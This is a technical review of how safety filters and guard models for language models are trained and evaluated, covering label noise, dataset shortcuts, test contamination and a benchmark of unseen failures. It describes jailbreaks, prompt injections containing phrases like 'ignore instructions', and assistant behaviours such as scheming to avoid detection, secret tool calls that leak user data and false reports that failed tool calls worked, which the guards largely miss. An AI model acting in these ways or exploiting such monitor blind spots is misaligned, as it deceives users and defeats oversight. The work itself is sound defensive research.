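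Even so, training on production traffic greatly improved the filter. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect filter. After training on about 90,000 public texts and 69,000 synthetic ones, the filter scored 0.09 for self-harm on production traffic. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from that traffic raised the score to 0.62.

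The rarity of harmful text also makes the annotators' work harder to check. If one text in a thousand is harmful, an annotator who marks everything as harmless will agree with an auditor 99.9% of the time. In each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore checked ten texts that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the filter had scored above 0.5. The team also split the training set in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. When a model's prediction differed from the label, the team flagged the text, and it audited a random portion of the flagged texts. If more than 30% of those were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts. This works well for scattered mistakes but misses those that annotators make consistently, because they appear in both halves and both models learn them.

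Several later filters use other sources. Ghosh and colleagues took their prompts from public datasets, and the Qwen team had language models write many of its prompts. Anthropic trained its 2025 system on harmless examples from outside contractors instead of its customers' conversations. This protects users' privacy, but the examples may resemble real traffic less closely.

### Language models as judges

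Labelling a million texts by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have language models do much of it. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, several Qwen models labelled the unlabelled part of the training data, and the team combined their labels by voting. On a smaller set with human labels, this method had an F1 above 0.9. If precision and recall were both 0.9, one in ten "unsafe" labels would be wrong, and one in ten unsafe texts would be labelled "safe". The report acknowledges that annotation noise remained, which the team tried to reduce by having another Qwen model make further corrections.

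*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, compared a model's labels with people's. Ten annotators checked each text in a sample against the written rule that applied to it. Their individual verdicts matched the model's label 88.1% of the time for simple queries, but only 72.6% for answers. The comparison cannot separate the model's errors from disagreement among the annotators. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, each pair of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of them.

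What a judge's errors do to a filter depends largely on whether they are random. Suppose that a judge marks a share a of harmless texts as unsafe and a share b of harmful texts as safe, whatever the texts contain. If r is the probability that a text is truly harmful, the judge labels it unsafe with probability

q = a + (1 − a − b) · r.

Cross-entropy trains the filter to estimate q instead of r. As long as a + b is less than 1, q increases with r, so with enough data the filter still ranks texts correctly. But the scale of its scores changes. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, the ideal score is 0.90 for a text that is certainly harmful and 0.02 for one that is certainly harmless. A threshold of 0.95 would flag nothing, so the operator would have to lower it.

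Systematic errors do more damage than random ones. Suppose a judge misses 80% of the harmful requests written in a certain slang. A filter trained on its labels will score such requests at about 0.2, and more labels from the same judge will only bring the score closer to 0.2. Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each mislabel 10% of texts independently, their majority vote will be wrong on about 3%. But if all three misread the slang, the vote will repeat the error. The judges for Qwen3Guard all came from one family of models, so they may well have made some of the same mistakes. And if the same judges also label the test set, the test will count the filter as correct when it reproduces their mistakes.

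Errors can also pass from one dataset to the next. In Aegis 2.0, annotators labelled whole conversations, so an "unsafe" label might refer to the user's prompt even when the answer was an appropriate refusal. For such conversations, Ghosh and colleagues had a jury of three language models label the answer separately. They chose the models and their instructions by how well the jury's labels correlated with those of WildGuard, an existing guard model. They report that GPT-4 generated 85% of WildGuard's training data. If that data misrepresented some harm, the error could pass to WildGuard, then to the jury, and finally to a filter trained on Aegis 2.0, without causing any disagreement between their labels.

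The researchers' filter was still substantially better at judging answers when they trained it on the jury's labels than when they gave each answer its conversation's label. One of their test sets came from WildGuard's developers, though, so part of the gain may reflect a shared idea of harm.

Newer filters also use WildGuard's training data. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on it and had GPT-4.1 add harm categories to the unsafe examples. They describe the category task as weakly supervised, meaning that its labels took little effort to produce and were not checked. Because GLiGuard changes its verdict to "unsafe" whenever it detects a harm category, errors in these labels can affect the final verdict.

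The Qwen team used disagreement between models to create the "controversial" label. It split the training data into two halves and trained two models on each, varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one model strict and the other loose. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and texts on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". This procedure finds texts close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, which are not always the ones that people disagree about. If people are divided over a topic but the training labels all favour one side, both models will probably take that side, and the topic will not count as controversial.

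### Synthetic examples written to order

A developer can also choose the label first and have a language model write a text to match. Markov and colleagues got their first examples of self-harm text this way, giving GPT-3 templates that specified details such as the narrator and the type of text. People then labelled the results. In a separate experiment, the researchers took the labels from the instructions instead, and added twice as many synthetic texts as they had labelled examples. The filter became worse, probably because of noise in the new labels.

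Sharma and colleagues relied much more heavily on synthetic examples for the first Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic presented in January 2025. They began with a "constitution", a set of written rules describing harmful and harmless content. For a filter against chemical weapons, the harmful content included acquiring, producing and weaponising the chemicals on the strictest list of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as evading controls on their sale. The harmless content included high-school chemistry, gardening advice and even computer viruses. In this dataset, "harmless" therefore means only that a text is unrelated to chemical weapons.

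The team then used a model trained to help with any request, harmful or not, to write queries for the categories in the rules. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to each query, and another model filtered out refusals. To make the examples more varied, the team paraphrased them, translated them and inserted them into known jailbreaks. These changes should leave the labels unchanged. For automated red-teaming, the team gave a model descriptions of known attack techniques and had it write new attacks based on the harmful queries. Finally, the team added pools of ordinary harmless texts to the training data.

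Each label comes from the instruction given to the model that writes the example, so the label is wrong whenever the model doesn't follow that instruction. For example, if the model refuses to give a harmful answer, its refusal ends up among the harmful examples unless someone removes it. Automated red-teaming caused a similar problem. It had helped an earlier prototype, but the team left it out of the chemical weapons filter because the supposedly benign examples it produced were too similar to the harmful ones.

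The harmless rules were important for catching attacks as well as for avoiding false alarms. Adding examples written from them improved robustness by over 40%, even though the training data already contained ordinary harmless texts. A filter that recognises harmless chemistry gives it lower scores, so the operator can set a lower threshold to catch more attacks without blocking too many legitimate requests.

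Sharma and colleagues tested the filter on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques and text transformations that they had not used to vary the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of these attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The filter wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 1.5% of those in the generally easier MMLU. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors, so the team attributes the errors to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry.

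The result on held-out attacks is strong evidence that the filter can recognise a known harm when it is disguised in a new way. It doesn't show whether the filter can recognise new harms, because every attack sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject the rules described in detail. Someone still has to name each harm in advance, but the team can then rewrite the rules and generate new training data without waiting to collect real examples.

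Human annotators can sometimes notice a harm that nobody has named. In Aegis 2.0, they could choose "Other" and describe the hazard in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues later sorted these descriptions into nine additional categories, including malware and manipulation. This method can catch only harms that appear in the texts annotators read.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Label errors can also make a good filter look bad. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 items labelled harmless, but 100 of them are actually harmful. A perfect filter flags exactly those 100, so its measured false positive rate is 1%, ten times a target of 0.1%. To meet the target, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the filter flags at most 10 of the 10,000 items, which would let through at least 90 of the harmful ones.

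More generally, let v be the share of items labelled harmless that are actually harmful. Then

measured false positive rate = (1 − v) · true false positive rate + v · recall on the mislabelled items.

With v = 1%, a filter that misses every mislabelled item and flags about 0.1% of the truly harmless ones will appear to meet the target. It scores better on the test than a perfect filter because its mistakes match the errors in the labels. A 1% error rate is not high for this kind of data. If all the disagreement among BeaverTails annotators came from independent mistakes, a majority vote of three would still get about 3% of the labels wrong.

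An operator can avoid labels by limiting the share of all conversations that the filter refuses, as Cunningham and colleagues did with WildChat. But any harmful conversations the filter refuses in the sample also count toward that limit, so it has to be more lenient with the rest than the operator intended.

Reviewing the flagged items by hand is a better solution. In the example, people would have to check only 100 items instead of 10,000 to discover that the filter had made no false alarms. Recall is much harder to correct, because the harmful items that both the labels and the filter missed are among the thousands that nobody has a reason to check.

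## When the filter learns the dataset instead of the harm

A filter can learn the wrong rule even if every label in its training data is correct. Developers usually combine many datasets, some of which contain only harmful texts and others only harmless ones. Anything that identifies the dataset then predicts the label. Mosscap, for example, is a collection of attempts to get a chatbot to reveal a password. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trains filters on a version in which every example begins with the same instructions to the chatbot and is labelled "malicious". A filter can classify all of these examples correctly by recognising the instructions. It might then flag a question about the weather if the same instructions come before it.

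A filter trained with cross-entropy gives the most weight to the clue that best predicts the label. Suppose half the training texts are harmful and the filter can use a text's content and its format. Content indicates the right label 90% of the time. Format indicates it 99% of the time, because nearly all the emails in the data are harmless and nearly everything else is harmful. If the two clues err independently, the best score is the sum of their log-odds, which are ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 for content and ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 for format. For a harmful email from a new source, content adds 2.2 and format subtracts 4.6, so the filter estimates the probability of harm as σ(−2.4) ≈ 0.08 and lets the email through. The same filter is right 99% of the time on held-out texts from the original sources.

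Shortcuts can also arise within a single dataset. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes some shortcuts in the data used to train models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The attack examples often contain phrases like "ignore instructions", which are rare in the harmless examples, and the attack usually comes near the end of the input.

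### Leaving out a dataset

Developers often test filters by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. Cross-validation cannot reveal that a filter has learned to recognise datasets, because each part contains texts from every dataset. Fomin instead trained on all but one of the datasets, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

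The benchmark has 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. The examples include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets, and ordinary prompts and emails. After Fomin merged one very small dataset into Mosscap, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious, five entirely harmless and six mixed. The main filter was a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

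This probe had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on left-out datasets, so the share of harmful-harmless pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four guarded models, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. Part of the gap may arise because Fomin calculated the AUC of 0.912 by pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe tends to score higher than another, a pair of texts from two datasets can be in the wrong order even though each probe ranks its own left-out dataset well.

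Six datasets came with an official test set, which allows a direct comparison of accuracy for the Llama probe:

| Dataset | Contents | Other examples from the dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
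| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small gaps mean little, but the large ones would matter in practice. A probe trained without the Enron emails flagged 17% of them, though all are harmless.

It is hard to predict which datasets a probe will perform poorly on. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama probe detected 91% of those in AdvBench and only 43% of those in HarmBench. The Llama probe also detected 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, whose attacks are instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of them.

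On five of the mixed datasets, the average gap in accuracy was 12.5 points, so datasets with only one label cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the gap may come from disagreement about what counts as an attack. Deepset's attacks, for instance, include prompts about political bias, which other datasets might treat as harmless. A filter trained on the other datasets would then get deepset's labels wrong even if it had learned no shortcut.

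Leaving out a dataset is meant to imitate the move to unfamiliar traffic. *CorrectGuard* (2026) does this with 13 public datasets because labelled production data was unavailable. How well the method works depends on the choice of datasets. If two are similar, leaving out only one is an easy test. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, as part of a test that removed whole categories of harm, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. About 10% of the benchmark is exact duplicates shared between harmless datasets, which makes the results on those datasets look somewhat better than they should. If none of the datasets resembles a service's real traffic, the measured performance may be too high or too low.

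The test also uses a fixed collection of attacks. Real attackers can keep changing their prompts until one gets through, so a filter that does well on every left-out dataset may still be easy to beat. Fomin recommends testing against active attackers as well.

### What the probes respond to

To test how easily the datasets can be told apart, Fomin trained another linear classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. Its accuracy was 89.1% using the activations directly and 96.6% using the output of a sparse autoencoder, compared with about 6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features. Here the list had 131,072 features, of which only about 47 were active for any one token. Researchers can often link such a feature to a recognisable topic or style.

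This makes it possible to ask which features a filter uses only because of one dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight in a probe trained without dataset i. The retention of the feature is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, about 1.9 when most of the datasets are left out, and 0.06 without Jayavibhav. Its retention is 0.06/2.0 = 0.03. Fomin found a real feature with this retention. It was active much more often in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made it look reliable.

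Fomin classifies a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe are shortcuts, as are 22 of 50 in the Gemma probe. The Llama count falls to 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 28 with a cut-off of 0.7.

A feature with low retention may still be related to harm. If only one dataset contains attempts to extract passwords, a feature that detects such attempts will lose its weight when that dataset is left out, even though a filter ought to use it. The low-retention features also don't explain the gap. Removing all 14 from the Llama probe changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carry much of the same information.

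In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that probes can respond to the form of a request. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, so the dataset an example came from determined its label. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same two datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly exceeded 95%.

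The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each harmful prompt with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb", for instance, became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded prompts from two of the datasets to change their structure as well, the probes flagged at most 17%. Vocabulary also had an effect, with a false positive rate of 40–80% on a set of safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

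More varied training data helps, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on only two datasets, and these caught at most 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench. Fomin's probe for the same model, trained on 16 datasets, caught 91% and 43%. The guarded models seem to contain information about harm that the probes don't use. When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether prompts were harmful, each answered correctly at least 96% of the time on every dataset. But these datasets are public, so they may have been in the models' pretraining data.

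### Attempts at repair

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data. Setting the shortcut features in the Gemma probe to zero worked best, raising accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points. Training the filter against a second network that predicts which dataset an example came from raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but the effects on individual datasets were erratic. Balancing harmful and harmless examples made almost no difference. Three methods that reweighted datasets or kinds of attack lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points.

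The seventh method did worst, and its failure helps explain why the problem is difficult. Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset and removed them. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by an average of 0.02 points. So some of the information that identifies datasets also helps detect attacks. This is plausible for InjecAgent, where recall fell by 34 points, because tool output helps distinguish that dataset and is also where its attacks are hidden. On LLMail, a collection of emails containing injections, recall rose by 21 points.

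Changing what the probe reads has worked better. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system discards the instruction before the model answers. On nine held-out attack datasets, the Llama probe's average AUC rose from 0.898 to 0.936.

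Asking the model to choose between the meaningless classes "A" and "B" gave almost the same AUC, 0.934. At a strict threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, however, the probe's average recall was 31% without an instruction, 51% with the meaningful classes and 22% with "A" and "B". An operator who looked only at AUC might choose the instruction that makes the deployed filter worse. The meaningful classes also raised recall substantially for Gemma, but only a little for Qwen. Even with them, the Llama probe missed about half the attacks from unfamiliar datasets at this threshold.

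### Comparison with production filters

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with two Meta filters, Llama Guard 3 and PromptGuard 2, and with Llama-3.1-8B itself, instructed to judge whether a prompt was safe. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that the probe flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the other method. The table gives recall, with the probe's result on left-out datasets in brackets.

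| | PromptGuard 2 (probe) | Llama Guard 3 (probe) | Prompted Llama (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Harmful requests | 37% (46%) | 97% (64%) | 86% (67%) |
| Jailbreaks | 49% (20%) | 29% (56%) | 60% (63%) |
| Injections in emails and documents | 37% (21%) | 27% (60%) | 7% (65%) |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100% (12%) | 15% (54%) | 32% (63%) |

The probe does better than Llama Guard on everything except harmful requests, which Meta mainly trained Llama Guard to detect. But at the lowest false positive rate, PromptGuard beats the probe on three of the four kinds of attack. Its perfect score on attempts to extract secrets is hard to interpret because these examples come from Mosscap and the small dataset merged into it, where all the prompts contain the same instructions and none are harmless. A filter that always flags those instructions would also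 score 100%.

The prompted Llama has no labelled training set to learn shortcuts from, but its performance depends heavily on the wording of its instruction. On about 10,000 prompts, the basic instruction caught 11% of injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. A version that mentioned this type of attack caught 23.5% and flagged 0.5%. Three worked examples raised these rates to 46% and 3.5%. When asked to act as a security analyst, the model caught 93% of injections but flagged 19% of harmless prompts, including 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. With that instruction, it would look like an excellent detector if the tester didn't report false positives.

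### Refusals as a sign of safety

Guard models can learn shortcuts from the way developers produce their examples. Developers often get safe responses to harmful prompts from a model with safety training, which tends to refuse, and harmful responses from a model without such training. Refusals are therefore nearly always labelled "safe". In WildGuard's training data, none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts is labelled "harmful". But a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

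In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether guard models had learned this association. They added a sentence of refusal to harmful responses. For 38% of the responses, at least one of three refusal sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless, compared with 0.7% for three control sentences without a refusal. They found the same shortcut in several other families of guard models, and it was usually stronger in the smaller versions.

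Two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it were much less affected. Refusal wording changed their verdicts on about 5% of harmful responses, not much more than the control sentences did. Aegis 2.0 includes safe responses that explain the danger or offer other help, so refusal wording is a weaker sign of safety in that data. This fits the explanation, but the guards also differ in other ways, such as the language models they started from.

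To repair a guard without retraining it, the researchers used sparse complementary masking, which keeps the guard's weights fixed and learns an on/off switch for each internal component. The method searches for a small set of components that reproduces the mistaken verdicts by itself, while the remaining components still give the right ones. The researchers then switched the small set off permanently. In seven guards, this removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they considered. On average, a refusal then changed the verdict on 3.4% of harmful responses, down from 16.4%. Average F1 on unmodified responses hardly changed, from 0.753 to 0.750, and the guards could still recognise genuine refusals.

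The repair worked less well for two guards that write out their reasoning, whose rates were still 8.5% and 11.7% afterwards. It also worked for refusals elsewhere in the response and on other datasets. But Feng, Zang and colleagues measured the improvement with the same three sentences they had used to find the faulty components, so it may be smaller for other wordings. Including harmful responses that contain refusals in the training data would address the cause more directly, but it would require retraining.

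Language models that act as judges can have a similar bias. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gave 11 language models two copies of the same answer, one beginning with an apology, and asked which was safer. Most preferred the apologetic copy, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. The effect was smaller in a more realistic test that compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points. A filter trained on such a judge's labels can pick up the same bias.

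### Test prompts that the filter has already seen

Leaving out a dataset is useful only if its texts are absent from the training data. Otherwise the test set is contaminated, and a filter can do well by remembering the examples. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports an extreme case. The classifier's training data included 899 of the 900 texts in a public test set, because the developers had used that set as a source of carefully labelled examples. They found the overlap by comparing the texts directly, and excluded the test set from their evaluation.

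Partial overlap is easier to overlook. An audit in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) found that 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection test set overlapped with the guard's training data, compared with 3.2% of ToxicChat. Such audits usually look for shared sequences of words. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), for example, reports that its training and test data share no ten-word sequences. This rules out long copied passages but not translations or paraphrases.

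When training and test data overlap, retraining without the overlapping examples is a better check because it measures whether the overlap affects the results. In *StepGuard* (2026), the training and test data contained similar software tools. The developers removed training examples with tools very similar to those in the tests and retrained the guard. Its performance did not consistently get worse.

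Outsiders can rarely run such checks, since many companies don't release their training data, but they can compare a guard's results on public and new prompts. Young (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, using 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. A 5-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

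The new set is small, so its results have a margin of error of about 8 points. Granite Guardian's drop could be due to chance, but Qwen3Guard's is too large for that. The two sets also differ in composition. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless chats, whereas 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. This difference does not explain Qwen3Guard's result, because Young's figures imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. Granite Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. Its small gap is weak evidence that it works well, since a guard that guessed at random would have no gap.

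Young suspects contamination but acknowledges that the comparison can't prove it. The new prompts put harmful requests in more plausible contexts than many of the public ones, so they may simply be harder. A fairer test would use new prompts whose harm people recognise as easily as that of the public ones.

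## Harms missing from the training data

A filter trained on correct labels can still fail on a kind of harm missing from its training data, even if it has learned no shortcuts. Many rules separate the harmful training examples from the harmless ones equally well, but they can classify a new kind of harm differently. The training loss is the same for all of them, so it gives no basis for choosing among them.

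A linear filter might read two features: x₁, which measures how much a conversation resembles a request for dangerous instructions, and x₂, which measures how badly the assistant misreports what a software tool did. The filter estimates the probability of harm as σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). If x₂ is 0 in every training example, w₂ has no effect on the loss and keeps the value it had before training, as in the logistic regression of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. If w₂ started at 0 and training arrived at w₁ = 2 and b = 0, a conversation about a shopping list with x₁ = −2 scores σ(−4) ≈ 0.02, however badly the assistant misreports what the tool did. Because this score is close to 0, an operator who sent only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would never find the conversation.

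Neural networks can be just as confident about unfamiliar inputs as about familiar ones. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common type. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number t, it eventually stays within one region. From then on the logits change in proportion to t, and one class's logit almost always grows further above the rest, so its probability approaches 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class whose logit grows faster than the others far from the data.

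The theorem applies only loosely to safety filters. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence cannot grow without limit if the inputs are bounded, and language models rescale their activations at every layer. But a filter can still misclassify a new harm with high confidence at a finite distance from the training data.

### What theory guarantees

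In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) worked out when a classifier trained on one source of data, S, can be expected to work on another, T. For any classifier h in a class H, such as all linear probes, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on the two sources. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on S and how often it disagrees on T. It is large if two classifiers can agree on nearly all the training texts and disagree on nearly all the new ones. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on S and T that any single classifier in H can achieve.

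To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier. The error of h on T is at most the error of h* on T plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. By the definition of d, this rate is at most ½ · d higher than their rate of disagreement on S. On S, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

For a new harm, the bound offers little comfort. An operator can estimate the divergence from unlabelled texts, roughly by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart, but this requires texts from the new source, and a harm that has not yet occurred provides none. Even with such texts, the guarantee is weak. The version of the bound for finite samples adds

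4 · √( (2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ),

where m is the number of unlabelled texts from each source, v measures the complexity of H, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For a linear probe that reads 4,096 activations, v is 4,097. With a million texts from each source and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 1.4, which is more than the largest possible error rate.

If the new harm looks very different from the training data, ½ · d is close to 1, and the bound does not rule out the filter being wrong every time. If the harm looks ordinary, d may be small but λ large, since a false report that a tool worked can read exactly like a true one. Calculating λ requires correct labels for the new source, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it as a term that cannot be estimated. Even a small bound does not guarantee that the filter will catch the new harm. If the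 harm makes up 1% of traffic and everything else is unchanged, ½ · d is at most 0.01, but the filter may still miss every case.

No training method can remove the difficulty altogether. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method with labelled training data but only unlabelled data from the new source is guaranteed to succeed unless the inputs are similar and some classifier does well on both sources. This remains true under covariate shift, where every text keeps its correct label. None of these results shows that a given filter will fail, because a filter can do far better than its guarantee. Its performance on the new source has to be measured.

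### A benchmark of unseen failures

Feng and colleagues, who described the assistant that lies about a failed function call, tested guard models on harms missing from their training data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), was published in May 2026. Companies train their guard models on so much safety data that it is hard to find a harm the data doesn't cover. A benchmark built from such harms would work only until companies added them to the training data for the next generation of models. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow dataset and tested them on seven known failures excluded from it.

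The prompts in the training set came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from Anthropic. One language model wrote answers with a specified degree of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each answer actually was. This produced 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations from the same source as the training data.

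The table gives the recall of the guard based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | What the assistant does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Known harms | Gives harmful answers like those in the training set | 90.8% |
| Controlling replies | Subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | 46.3% |
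| Scheming | Plans how to pursue a harmful goal without detection | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone | 2.8% |
| False reports about tools | Pretends that a missing tool exists or a failed call worked | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security flaw | 0.0% |

Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8%, but this figure includes the known harms. The average for the seven unseen failures alone is 31.3%.

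The guard flagged none of the 1,998 examples of insecure code. It flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, so flagging code at random at that rate would have caught more. The guard may have failed to detect the security flaws, or it may have detected them but not classified them as harmful, because nothing similar was labelled "unsafe" in its training data. The benchmark can't show which explanation is correct.

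Recall was highest for the failures most like the training data. The prompts for controlling replies, sycophancy and scheming also came from HH-RLHF, so only the answers were unusual, and some of those were fairly ordinary bad advice. One controlling reply, for example, tells a customer without a receipt to lie to the shop and make a scene. To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues used a language model to search samples of the guard's training data for each failure. It flagged controlling replies in 7.8% of the sample and each of the other failures in less than 3%. They attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes. If some of the matches for controlling replies were correct, the 82.7% is not entirely a result for an unseen harm.

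Larger guards did better, but not on the hardest failures. Qwen2.5's average recall on the seven failures rose from 21.5% with 1.5 billion parameters to 28.5% with 32 billion. None of the six guards flagged any insecure code. Using the highest score from five guards did not help, because they made much the same mistakes.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

Besides the guard's estimate of harm, an operator can use a separate score that measures how unlike the training data a conversation is. Such a score requires no examples of the new harm. Feng and colleagues tested two such scores, both fitted to the safe training conversations only. (Some filters rely on scores of this kind alone and use no harmful examples at all.)

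The first is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The researchers fine-tuned a model to predict whole safe conversations, token by token. For a conversation with tokens t₁, …, tₙ, its perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σₖ ln p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) ).

A few surprising tokens make little difference to the perplexity of a long conversation. If the model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If five of those tokens instead have a probability of 1/1000, it rises only to 4.6. In one MOOD conversation, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Few of the tokens in that conversation have high perplexity, whereas a sycophantic answer contains flattery throughout.

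The second score is the Mahalanobis distance. Let ψ be the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of a conversation, and let μ and C be the mean and covariance matrix of these activations over the safe training conversations. The distance is

M(x) = √( (ψ − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (ψ − μ) ).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a conversation's activations are from the mean for safe conversations, relative to how much safe conversations usually vary in that direction. Suppose safe conversations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. A conversation 10 units from the mean has a distance of 1 if it differs only in the first direction and 10 if it differs only in the second.

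Feng and colleagues added the unfamiliarity score to the guard's own score:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + β · S_unfamiliar(x).

They chose the largest weight β that did not lower recall on known harms at a 1% false positive rate, so the unseen failures did not influence the choice. To use both measures, they set S_unfamiliar to the average of the two normalised values.

With both measures, the published average for the Gemma 2 9B guard rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, and the average for the seven unseen failures alone rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0% on jailbreaks and from 37.1% to 51.4% on scheming. But the combined filter still caught only 2.2% of hidden tool calls, 0.7% of false reports about tools and 0.6% of insecure code. The Mahalanobis distance without perplexity caught slightly more of these three, at 8.5%, 2.7% and 1.8% respectively.

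To understand where the distance helps, the researchers plotted the activations of the largest Qwen guard. Known safe and unsafe conversations lay mostly along a single line. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lay along this line, so they looked fairly familiar. The tool failures and insecure code lay far from it, and adding the distance produced the largest relative gains on them. The absolute gains were small, with recall on insecure code rising from 0% to only 3.2%.

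The two measures also helped small guards. With both measures, the smallest Qwen guard caught 29.9% of the unseen failures on average, slightly more than a guard 20 times its size caught without them. The largest Gemma guard gained only 0.4 points, and Feng and colleagues suspect their training settings did not suit it.

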